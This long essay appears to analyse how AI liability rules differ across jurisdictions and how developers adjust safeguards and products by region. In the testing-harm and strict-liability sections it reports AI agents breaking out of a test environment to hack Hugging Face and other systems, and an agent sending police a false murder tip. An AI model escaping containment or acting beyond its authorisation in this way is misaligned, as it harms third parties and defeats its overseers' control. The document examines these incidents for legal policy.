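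Existing companies may respond differently. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied companies whose workers had been exposed to substances that scientists newly identified as carcinogens. Companies with weak balance sheets were especially likely to respond by expanding, often by buying unrelated businesses. This does not directly contradict Ringleb and Wiggins, because a company cannot escape claims from workers it has already exposed by outsourcing the work later. But it does show that higher liability does not always lead to smaller firms.

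### Parent companies and their subsidiaries' pollution

A large company can also put dangerous work into a subsidiary, much as tanker owners divided their fleets into one-ship companies. How much this protects the parent depends on when courts make parents pay for their subsidiaries' liabilities. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2020) tests whether parents' responsibility for these liabilities affects pollution.

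Before 1998, a parent company's liability under Superfund depended on where its subsidiary's plant was. Federal appeals courts, which each cover a group of states, disagreed about when a parent counted as an "operator" of the plant. In some regions, a parent could be liable because it had the power to control the subsidiary, or because it actually did. Elsewhere, it was generally liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. A parent whose subsidiaries had plants in California and Texas therefore faced a different rule in each state.

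In June 1998, the Supreme Court ended the split with *United States v. Bestfoods*, which made a parent liable only if it had abused the corporate form or run the polluting plant itself. The ruling changed little in Texas but limited what parents could owe in California. Suppose a subsidiary worth $10 million caused contamination that cost $43 million to clean up, about the average for a site on the federal priority list. A California parent might have had to pay the other $33 million before the ruling, but afterward it would usually lose only the subsidiary.

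Akey and Appel compared the two groups of plants from 1994 to 2003, using reports that companies must make to the EPA. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants with the same parent, and allowed for differences between chemicals and for each plant's usual emissions. In the regions where parents gained protection, subsidiaries' toxic releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% relative to those of plants elsewhere. These plants also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution.

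The pattern fits the liability explanation well. Output and employment did not noticeably change, so the extra pollution came from less precaution rather than more production. The increase was concentrated in financially weak subsidiaries, whose parents were most likely to have to pay. Plants with no parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, did not pollute more.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of clean-up laws, because the affected states did not choose the change. The Supreme Court imposed it on all of them to settle a disagreement about the wording of a federal statute. However, there were only 11 regions, which makes the margin of error hard to estimate, and companies report their own emissions. The study also measures pounds of pollution, much of it placed in landfills, rather than accidents or illness.

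The study found that a single parent company treated its plants differently depending on the liability rule where each one stood. Comparisons between states cannot show this, and it is relevant to a developer under two rules. The two-setting example predicts the same behavior when each precaution protects only one setting, as new equipment at one plant does. The study does not show what companies would do with a precaution that protected every site at once.

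The way companies arrange their subsidiaries suggests something similar. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and it could mean that companies place their dirtiest work furthest from the parent, or that managers far from the parent become less careful.

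### How to read a comparison of strict and lenient places

The problem of dangerous places adopting stricter laws goes well beyond chemical spills. Alberini and Austin cite research by Levinson on state taxes on hazardous waste. States that already received a lot of waste had raised their taxes to discourage it, which made high taxes seem to attract waste from other states. Once Levinson allowed for this, he found that higher taxes reduced the shipments.

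The bias can also make strict liability look more effective than it is, if powerful industries keep strict laws out of the states where they do the most damage. States with many large mining operations were less likely to adopt strict liability, possibly because the industry lobbied against it. Alberini and Austin, in *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*, add that states without strict liability may have had less money to spend on environmental problems, or may have had other programmes that did the same job. Readers therefore need to know why each place has its rule before trusting a comparison. The same applies to the drug study, since states may have capped damages because of trends in medicine or litigation that also affected prescriptions.

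Risk displacement creates a different error, which instruments cannot remove. Suppose two states each have 50 injuries a year. One adopts strict liability, and a plant that causes 10 injuries a year moves across the border to the other. The strict state now has 40 injuries and the lenient one has 60. Strict liability appears to prevent a third of injuries when the two states are compared, but the total is still 100. A study can detect this only by tracking where the activity goes as well as the injuries in each state.

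Both problems would affect comparisons of AI injuries between countries. A country might impose strict liability on medical chatbots because several patients had died, and its record could look worse than its neighbours' for years even if the law worked. Its record could also improve only because developers had withdrawn their chatbots and patients were using foreign ones. The most informative cases would be those where a court or a higher level of government changed the rule for reasons unrelated to local injuries, as the Supreme Court did in 1998.

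## Where AI liability already differs by setting

From 9 December 2026, every European Union (EU) country has to make software companies strictly liable for injuries that their defective products cause. The EU imposed this change on its members, much as the US Supreme Court imposed *Bestfoods* on the American regions. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, while those released by that date stay under rules from 1985. Researchers could one day compare models released just before and just after the cut-off, although a developer that knew the date could have rushed out its riskiest products before it.

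### What the EU directive covers

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the 1985 rules covered software. The new directive's recitals, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, settle the question by classing software as a product, whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. This makes the rule milder than the one for falling satellites. But a court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence, or if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult.

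Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data that the owner did not use for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The seller may therefore owe a family compensation if an agent deletes their photographs, but the directive gives them no claim if it loses their savings on a bad trade.

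The directive also excludes information, which could matter a great deal for chatbots. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours rather than minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a wrong dose from a chatbot is also just information. The better argument is probably that the software is a product and it produced the wrong dose, but courts have yet to decide.

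Liability can also depend on how a developer supplies its model. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A researcher who posts a model for anyone to use is exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services. A start-up that sells a medical chatbot built on the researcher's model is liable for the whole chatbot, including the model.

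Even a model that never leaves the company can fall under the directive. The directive counts anyone who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and a product is put into service when someone first uses it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Suppose a laboratory in Paris uses an unreleased model to write its software, and the model breaks into a home computer in Munich and destroys the owner's photographs. The owner has a plausible strict liability claim under the directive, although the laboratory might argue that a pure test is not commercial use. If the laboratory were in San Francisco and had never offered or used the model in Europe, the owner would probably have to prove fault under ordinary German law, even though the harm still happened in Munich.

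EU member states can still have different liability rules. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a member state can remove this defence under certain conditions. AI models often fail in ways that surprise their developers, so the defence could determine the outcome of many cases.

Countries will also differ for a while because some are late in implementing the EU directive. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for national laws. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament. A directive generally does not bind private companies until national law implements it. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording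 allowed, and a victim who still lost out might be able to sue Austria.

### Rules that Europe proposed and dropped

In 2020, the European Parliament made the clearest proposal to split AI liability by type of use. It would have made operators of listed high-risk systems strictly liable, while operators of other systems could have avoided liability by showing that they took proper care. The law would have applied whenever an AI system caused harm in the EU, so operators could not have avoided it by staying abroad.

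The plan also capped compensation, which could have made the strict rule cheaper for operators than the fault rule. The operator of a high-risk system would have owed at most €2 million for all the deaths and injuries from one accident. For other systems, national law would have set the amount, usually without a cap. If an accident killed ten people and compensation was €1 million each, the operator of a high-risk system would have paid €2 million. The operator of another system, with a 50% chance of proving it had taken due care, would have expected to pay €5 million. The strict rule would still have cost operators more for the small accidents that make up most claims, but it would have given them less reason to prevent disasters.

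In 2022 the European Commission proposed a weaker measure, the AI Liability Directive. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made fault easier to prove against AI companies. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presumed that a company's carelessness caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The European Parliament debated the directive's withdrawal in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, wanted the directive back, while Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. The disagreement did not follow party lines exactly. In an interview for *Is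 Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute named Axel Voss, also of the centre-right, among those who saw gaps in the law.

One weakness in Kokalari's argument is that the fines regulators can impose under the AI Act do not compensate anyone. But reviving the 2022 directive unchanged would not make AI companies answer for harm "like any manufacturer", because victims would still have to establish fault. It would mainly benefit people and companies whose losses the product directive does not cover.

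### American states and Congress

In the United States, liability for accidents comes mainly from state law, and most claims against AI developers depend on negligence. According to Lawfare, courts treat a breach of industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence. This gives developers a reason to match their rivals' safety practices, but less reason to exceed them. It may also discourage developers from adopting ambitious standards that a court could later hold against them.

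Strict product liability is available in most states, but it varies when the complaint concerns a product's design:

| State | What someone injured by a design generally has to prove |
|---|---|
| California | The design caused the injury; the company must then show that its benefits outweigh its risks |
| Texas | A safer and workable alternative design existed |
| North Carolina | The company failed to take reasonable care |

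California also lets some victims argue simply that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Texas rule could be very hard to meet in a chatbot case, because the victim might have to show that a differently trained model would have avoided the harm without becoming much less useful. Few people outside the developer could test this.

These rules help only if a court regards the AI system as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a parent's product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI, brought after a teenager's suicide, to go ahead. The judge distinguished defects in the app from the ideas in its answers. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy, so a plaintiff who wins such a case may not be able to collect damages.

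Some states have passed laws aimed at AI. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. Victims must still prove the rest of their case, including negligence where the claim requires it. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power, requires safety plans and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but does not make developers compensate victims. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

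A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would have made developers strictly liable to people who did not use the model, when the model did something that would have been a legal wrong if a human had done it. The bill distinguished users from non-users, much as Polinsky and Shavell distinguish customers from strangers.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would have divided liability in different ways. The AI LEAD Act would have let people anywhere in the country sue developers over defective AI systems, while allowing states to be stricter. The RISE Act would have shielded developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their models, if the developers published enough about how the models worked. Under the RISE Act, a patient harmed by a chatbot at home could have sued the developer, but a patient whose doctor consulted the same chatbot could usually have sued only the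 doctor. In the drug study, doctors prescribed more where manufacturers took over their liability. The RISE Act would have moved liability toward doctors, so it might have made them more reluctant to use AI, even when it would have helped.

Other federal efforts have tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state's liability law, so developers still face up to 50 sets of rules unless Congress replaces them or courts strike them down.

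By autumn 2026, some senators wanted more liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push on 30 September for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. A nationwide rule of this kind would reduce the differences between states, but not those between the United States and other countries.

### Automated driving in Britain and Germany

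Self-driving cars have had specific liability rules for longer than chatbots have. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a public road. The victim does not have to prove fault, and the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If a human was driving, the victim has to prove negligence, so the rule can change mid-journey when the driver turns self-driving on or off.

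In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable whoever or whatever is driving. Automation changes only the ceiling, which doubles.

| | Great Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim first | The car's insurer | The keeper, through compulsory insurance |
| Victim must prove fault if a human was driving | Yes | No |
| Victim must prove fault if the car was driving itself | No | No |
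| Limit for deaths and injuries when the car was driving itself | None | €10 million per accident |

Suppose a self-driving car hits a coach and causes injuries worth €30 million. A British insurer would owe the whole amount. A German keeper would owe €10 million under strict liability, and the victims would need another claim for the rest, such as one against a negligent driver or the maker of a defective car.

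Neither Germany nor Britain makes the software developer pay the victim first, so the developer's incentive depends on whether the insurer recovers the money from the developer. A German insurer can take over the victim's claim under the new EU directive when the directive applies to the car. A British insurer has to rely on negligence or on British product law, which dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover software on its own. A developer selling in Germany could therefore face different pressure to improve its software than one selling in Britain, even if victims in both countries received full compensation. But the same basic training largely serves both markets, so a developer selling driving systems in both countries would probably make much the same improvements for both.

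### Harm during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of the company's research environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models were running with reduced safeguards so the company could measure their full hacking ability, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, counts at least four breaches and says OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible.

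Most of the European rules would not have covered this. The product directive had not started to apply, it compensates people, not companies, and it excludes data used for work. OpenAI had also not released the experimental models. Even today, a person in Europe harmed by a similar test would need to show that the developer had put the model into service in the EU.

Under American negligence law, careless testing is negligent whether or not a product ever goes on sale. But courts in many states, including California, generally refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses. A company that spends a million dollars investigating a computer break-in may therefore struggle to recover the money if the intruder caused no physical damage. Anti-hacking statutes cover such costs, but they generally require intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when no person chose the target.

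On 29 September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group also accuses OpenAI of ignoring agents it knew were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

In the second suit, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and competing unfairly. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that some attacks reached foreign government databases. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

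California's claims depend largely on what OpenAI did as a business in the state, so they can cover tests that harmed people elsewhere. But the penalties may have little to do with the harm. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations, though, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than any penalty.

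If strict liability starts only at release, developers may take too little care before then. Training a model not to attack other computers is a shared precaution, because it protects people both during tests and afterwards. A secure test environment protects outsiders only during tests, so a strict rule for released products gives the developer no reason to pay for one. Delaying release would also postpone strict liability, even if the company kept using the model internally for months. The EU's rule on products made for one's own use narrows this gap, but mainly for developers that work in Europe.

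### Is advanced AI abnormally dangerous?

American courts apply strict liability to blasting and other activities they consider abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, without requiring a sale or a defect. Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because some risk to computer systems remains however careful everyone is. Courts would then no longer have to use cutting-edge research to work out what reasonable care required. Under Porcaro's approach, the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it might each be liable for the full harm. Weil, another law professor, compares developing the most advanced models to keeping a tiger and makes a similar argument for strict liability.

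Under the usual legal test, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon. Porcaro acknowledges that the physical harm requirement is an obstacle, because stolen data and lost money are not physical harm. A court might find that an attack on a hospital or a power station fits the rule more easily.

Whether AI is uncommon depends on which activity a court looks at. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is about as common as driving, but only a few companies test models that can break into other people's computers. Shavell objects to exempting common activities, so he would give this part of the test little weight.

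A harder question is whether better care would have prevented the harm. In 1990 a federal appeals court considered a case about a chemical leak from a railway wagon near Chicago. The railway wanted the manufacturer that shipped the chemical to be held strictly liable. Judge Richard Posner refused because ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. He reasoned that strict liability is most useful when care cannot remove the danger, because it encourages people to move the activity or do less of it.

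California's complaint is awkward for supporters of strict liability because it describes the Hugging Face attack as foreseeable and blames a flawed test environment and poor supervision. If that is right, negligence may be enough. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is still adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. The strongest evidence for strict liability would be agents escaping from a test that had good containment and constant monitoring. But even when an accident was avoidable, negligence can be hard to prove if the developer has all the records, which is another reason to prefer a strict rule.

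An older version of this doctrine's test, which many states still use, asks whether the activity suits the place where it happens. Blasting may escape strict liability in a desert but not in a city. For AI, the equivalent might be the difference between testing on isolated machines and on machines with a route to the internet. Strict liability for tests on connected machines would give developers a reason to move dangerous tests to safer conditions, a form of relocation that lawmakers should want.

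Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, argues that liability could halt the growth that software has brought. It also explains that developers have long been hard to sue, partly because nobody has settled what careful software development involves. The lack of a settled standard is an objection to negligence rules at least as much as to strict liability.

Kahn also objects that strict liability might not work, might discourage open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that had to pay for a customer's mistakes anyway might decide it could run the service more safely itself. Residual liability raises the same worry about open source.

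Another incident that Kahn describes gives some support to the first objection. One of Anthropic's agents tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the police a false tip about a murder. The forms were incomplete and a spam filter caught the tip, so there was almost nothing to compensate. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm, so even an alarming near miss costs it very little. Its incentive to invest in safety then depends on its fear of a future disaster, and the damages from one may be more than it could pay. Requiring companies to report such incidents would probably do more good than changing the liability rule.

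OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a narrower framework that, Stanciuc reports, would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Liability would then depend on what a model can do rather than where someone uses it, and moving the model abroad would not make it less capable. A developer that measures its own model's capabilities would have a reason to test less thoroughly or to stop just short of the threshold, so the framework would work better with outside testers. It would also leave out harms such as bad medical advice.

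The case for strict liability seems strongest for hazardous tests of unreleased models. Few companies run them, the victims are strangers who have not agreed to anything, and the product rules mostly do not apply. The case is weaker for everyday uses, where customers can take precautions and often benefit from the activity. Since liability is mostly state law, as Porcaro points out, one legislature could adopt this rule without waiting for Congress, but that would give developers a reason to run their tests in another state.

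### Can a developer choose its rule by moving?

For most injuries, European courts start from the place of injury when deciding which country's law applies, so a developer does not change the applicable law by moving its offices. For defective products, they apply the law of the country where the victim lives if the product was marketed there. If it was not, they look to the country where the victim acquired the product, and then to the country where the damage occurred, with the same condition for each.

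Suppose a chatbot sold in France injures a patient who lives in Lyon. French law will normally apply whether the developer is in California or Singapore. The result could change if the developer had never offered the chatbot in France and the patient had bypassed its access restrictions, because a company that could not reasonably have foreseen sales in a country can rely on the law of the place where it is based. A California developer can therefore reduce its exposure to French law much more by withdrawing from the French market than by moving out of California.

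Which law American courts will apply is less predictable. Some states apply the law of the place of injury, but most also weigh where the conduct happened, where the parties are based, and which state has the greater interest in applying its law. California courts ask which state's policies would be harmed more if its law did not apply. A developer's move could therefore affect some American cases, particularly claims for punitive damages, where courts often look to the place of the misconduct.

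Foreign victims may also find it hard to sue in the United States. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, an American judge sent the victims' claims to India, although the parent company was American. The company settled there for $470 million. An AI developer's foreign victims could face the same obstacle, even if the developer made all the important decisions in San Francisco.

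Accidents during testing are different because the developer may not know which countries its agents will reach. If escaped agents damage computers in ten countries, a European court might have to apply ten national laws, one for each part of the damage. The location of the damage may also be unclear, for example if a French company's data is stored on a server in Ireland but the company suffers the loss in Paris. A developer can't easily choose a lenient rule for harm whose location it can't predict, but it can move the tests away from a regulator such as California's attorney general. Moving them could also affect its liability, because a European court assessing fault may take account of the safety rules where the tests took place.

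Developers can also use contracts to influence which rule applies, by asking customers to accept a particular country's law or to settle disputes through private arbitration. American courts usually enforce arbitration clauses, even against consumers. But the EU directive does not let companies use contracts to escape liability to injured people, and people who never accepted the terms are not bound by them anywhere.

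Winning under a strict law also does little for a victim who cannot collect damages. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI-written search summaries. In the United States, Section 230 protects internet companies from liability for information that others provide, though it is doubtful whether this covers a summary written by the company's own AI. Another American statute stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that conflict with Section 230 or with American protections for free speech. That statute helps Google very little, because Google has offices and income in Germany. But a small American developer with no assets abroad could ignore a German defamation judgment unless it wanted to do business in Germany.

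Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. That uncertainty makes relocating less attractive, because a company cannot be sure that the new jurisdiction will be more lenient. A company can change its products much faster than it can move its headquarters, by withholding a feature from one country or refusing one type of customer.

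## How AI developers vary products and safeguards from place to place

Anthropic sells the same AI model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone can use Fable, but filters block certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. The safeguards therefore depend on who the customer is and what the work is for. A developer could just as easily make them depend on the customer's country.

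### Shared and setting-specific safeguards

Anthropic cleaned and filtered the training data, then trained the model to behave according to a written set of values. Both steps shaped the weights, so they affect every customer of either version. The misuse filters run alongside the model, and Anthropic can adjust them without retraining it. Other common safeguards sort in roughly the same way:

| Safeguard | Type | Reason |
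|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Shared | Varying it by country would mean training another model |
| Safety training | Mostly shared | A developer could train regional variants, but would have to test each one |
| Pre-release testing | Mostly shared | Findings about the weights apply everywhere, findings about one set of filters do not |
| Misuse filters | Setting-specific | The developer can switch them on or off for each customer |
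| Access checks | Setting-specific | They depend on who is asking |
| Monitoring | Setting-specific | The developer chooses whose use to check, and how closely |
| Regional settings | Setting-specific | They exist to treat countries differently |
| Human review of answers | Setting-specific | A reviewer can work on only one use at a time |

The two types are not always clearly separate. Anthropic found that Claude handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where it receives written safety instructions. A start-up that builds an app on Claude writes its own instructions, so its users may not get that protection. Shared training can also protect some people better than others. The quality of Claude's answers varies by language, and their safety may too.

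Putting a safeguard in a model's weights rather than in a filter can extend the effect of one country's liability law to another. Suppose a safeguard prevents $5 million of harm a year in each of two countries, but also blocks some harmless requests, which costs the developer $2 million a year in lost sales in each. The developer pays for all the harm in country A but only a fifth of it in country B. If the safeguard is a filter, the developer keeps it in A and switches it off in B, where it would save only $1 million in damages. If the safeguard is in the weights, the developer has to make one choice for both countries. Removing it would win back $4 million in sales but add $6 million in damages, so the developer keeps it, and people in B benefit from A's law.

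Anthropic set Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters to block some harmless requests because it wanted a wider safety margin, but it reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5's filters produced at launch. More accurate filters cost developers fewer sales, so developers have less reason to switch them off where liability is weak.

OpenAI also varies access by customer. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release its Astra model widely but at first limit the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers. Prices seem to vary less than safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both versions at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Similarly, a drug company charges one price although its liability differs from state to state.

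Developers seldom publish what they spend on each kind of safeguard, so outsiders can't calculate what share of that spending protects everyone. OpenAI gave one well-known figure in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. Any method the team found would have been a shared precaution. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and people familiar with its work told reporters that it had never received the promised computing power.

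### Withholding a product from one region

In June 2026 Apple announced a new version of its assistant, Siri AI, but said it would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU at launch. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology platforms give rivals equal access. Apple argued that the law would force it to let any company's assistant reach users' data without essential protections. The European Commission replied that nothing in the law prohibits new products and that the decision was Apple's alone, according to Chan (2026) in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*. Apple had proposed an 18-month gradual rollout, which the Commission regarded as a request for an exemption.

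Apple withheld Siri AI from phones and tablets in Europe, but Europeans could still expect it on their Macs, because Apple's duties under the Act cover its phone and tablet software but not its Mac software. A developer facing strict liability for medical uses in one country might respond just as narrowly, blocking medical questions there while still selling everything else.

Such delays can be temporary. Apple also kept an earlier set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, out of the EU in 2024, then released them on European iPhones in spring 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no timeline for ending the new delay. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the country's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and restored it about four weeks later. By then OpenAI had added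 an age check for new Italian users and a form that let people across the EU object to the use of their data in training. Both changes were specific to where users were, and the underlying model stayed the same.

State laws in the US can also lead developers to change what they offer in a particular place. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and a counselling app called Ash then stopped serving people there. The ban applied to one type of use in one state, as a state's strict liability rule for medical AI would.

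Sometimes a company cannot separate the people a rule covers from everyone else. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, though its other models stayed available. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government had lifted the controls by 1 July.

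Americans therefore lost access under a rule that did not apply to them, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality. A liability rule could likewise affect people it doesn't cover if it depended on something the developer can't observe, such as whether a question comes from a patient or a novelist. But Anthropic had only hours to respond. A developer that expected such a rule to last would have a reason to build checks to tell the two groups apart and treat them differently.

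### Evidence from privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is better evidence of how companies respond to a strict rule in one large market. It covers any company that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever the company is. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

Google and Facebook responded by introducing new privacy policies worldwide that seemed to meet the European standard. Facebook also changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America contracted with its American company instead of its Irish one, which kept them outside the European law. Those users could get much the same privacy settings as Europeans, but Facebook would face less liability if it broke its promises to them. The choice of contracting company also matters in AI, where Anthropic,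 for example, supplies its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area through an Irish subsidiary.

Researchers disagree about how many companies applied the European standard elsewhere. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found that 75% of the companies they studied used the same privacy policy on their American and European websites. Their results fit the idea that running two standards is expensive, and do not suggest that companies feared European fines over their American policies. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, found that most American online services gave Europeans more protection than Americans. In ProMarket, Frankenreiter called Google's and Facebook's worldwide policies "outliers, not the norm".

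The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. A company can publish a single policy worldwide that grants extra rights only to Europeans, so users elsewhere would get less protection under the same wording. The samples may also differ, since a company that runs a separate European website is probably larger than the average online service.

Websites' behavior is more informative than their policies. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites from 12 months before the GDPR took effect to six months after, recording how often each one contacted outside technology providers, such as advertising services. The websites, including those that the law did not bind, substantially reduced these contacts. Some of the unbound websites may have acted out of caution, or their providers may have changed their services for everyone. Such a change by a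 provider would resemble an AI developer changing the weights that all its customers share.

Many app developers appear to have left the market instead. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by about a third by the end of 2018. The rate of new app launches fell by 47%. Janßen and colleagues often found new apps late, which would have made the most recent quarters seem to have fewer launches than they did. To correct for this, they compared only apps found within the same time after launch.

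They argue that the missing new apps would have been useful, because the number of apps that reached 10,000 installations within about a year of launch fell almost as much as the number of launches. The existing apps that disappeared probably mattered less, because developers had the most reason to abandon apps with few users.

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) points out that *GDPR and the Lost Generation* has no comparison group. This is a serious weakness, because other changes around 2018 could explain some of the decline. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that unaffected apps were hard to find because the law reaches companies everywhere. They can partly answer the objection with data from Apple's store, where launches also fell by about half, so a decision by Google alone can't easily explain the drop in new apps. But the Apple data don't cover apps that disappeared, so the claim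 that the GDPR removed a third of existing apps is much less secure than the claim that it discouraged new ones.

An October 2019 survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence of withdrawal. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. One respondent had removed several small apps to reduce risk while the legal situation was uncertain. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business. The law reduced the supply of apps, though probably by less than the headline figures suggest.

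Large AI developers are less likely than small ones to leave a market as big as the EU. If complying with a law costs $1 million a year, a developer that earns $1 billion in Europe will pay, while a start-up that earns $500,000 there will leave. Liability puts small firms at less of a disadvantage than a fixed cost does, because expected damages grow with the number of users, but getting legal advice and finding an insurer still take a larger share of a small firm's resources. A strict rule for AI could therefore leave most Europeans with the same large models but fewer specialised products built on them.

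### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can also respond to strict rules for released products by not releasing a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic used heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data, but did not plan to sell. The company then uses the model in its own offices.

In November 2026 the question broadened to whether developers should release their strongest models anywhere. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought training should stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety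 requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

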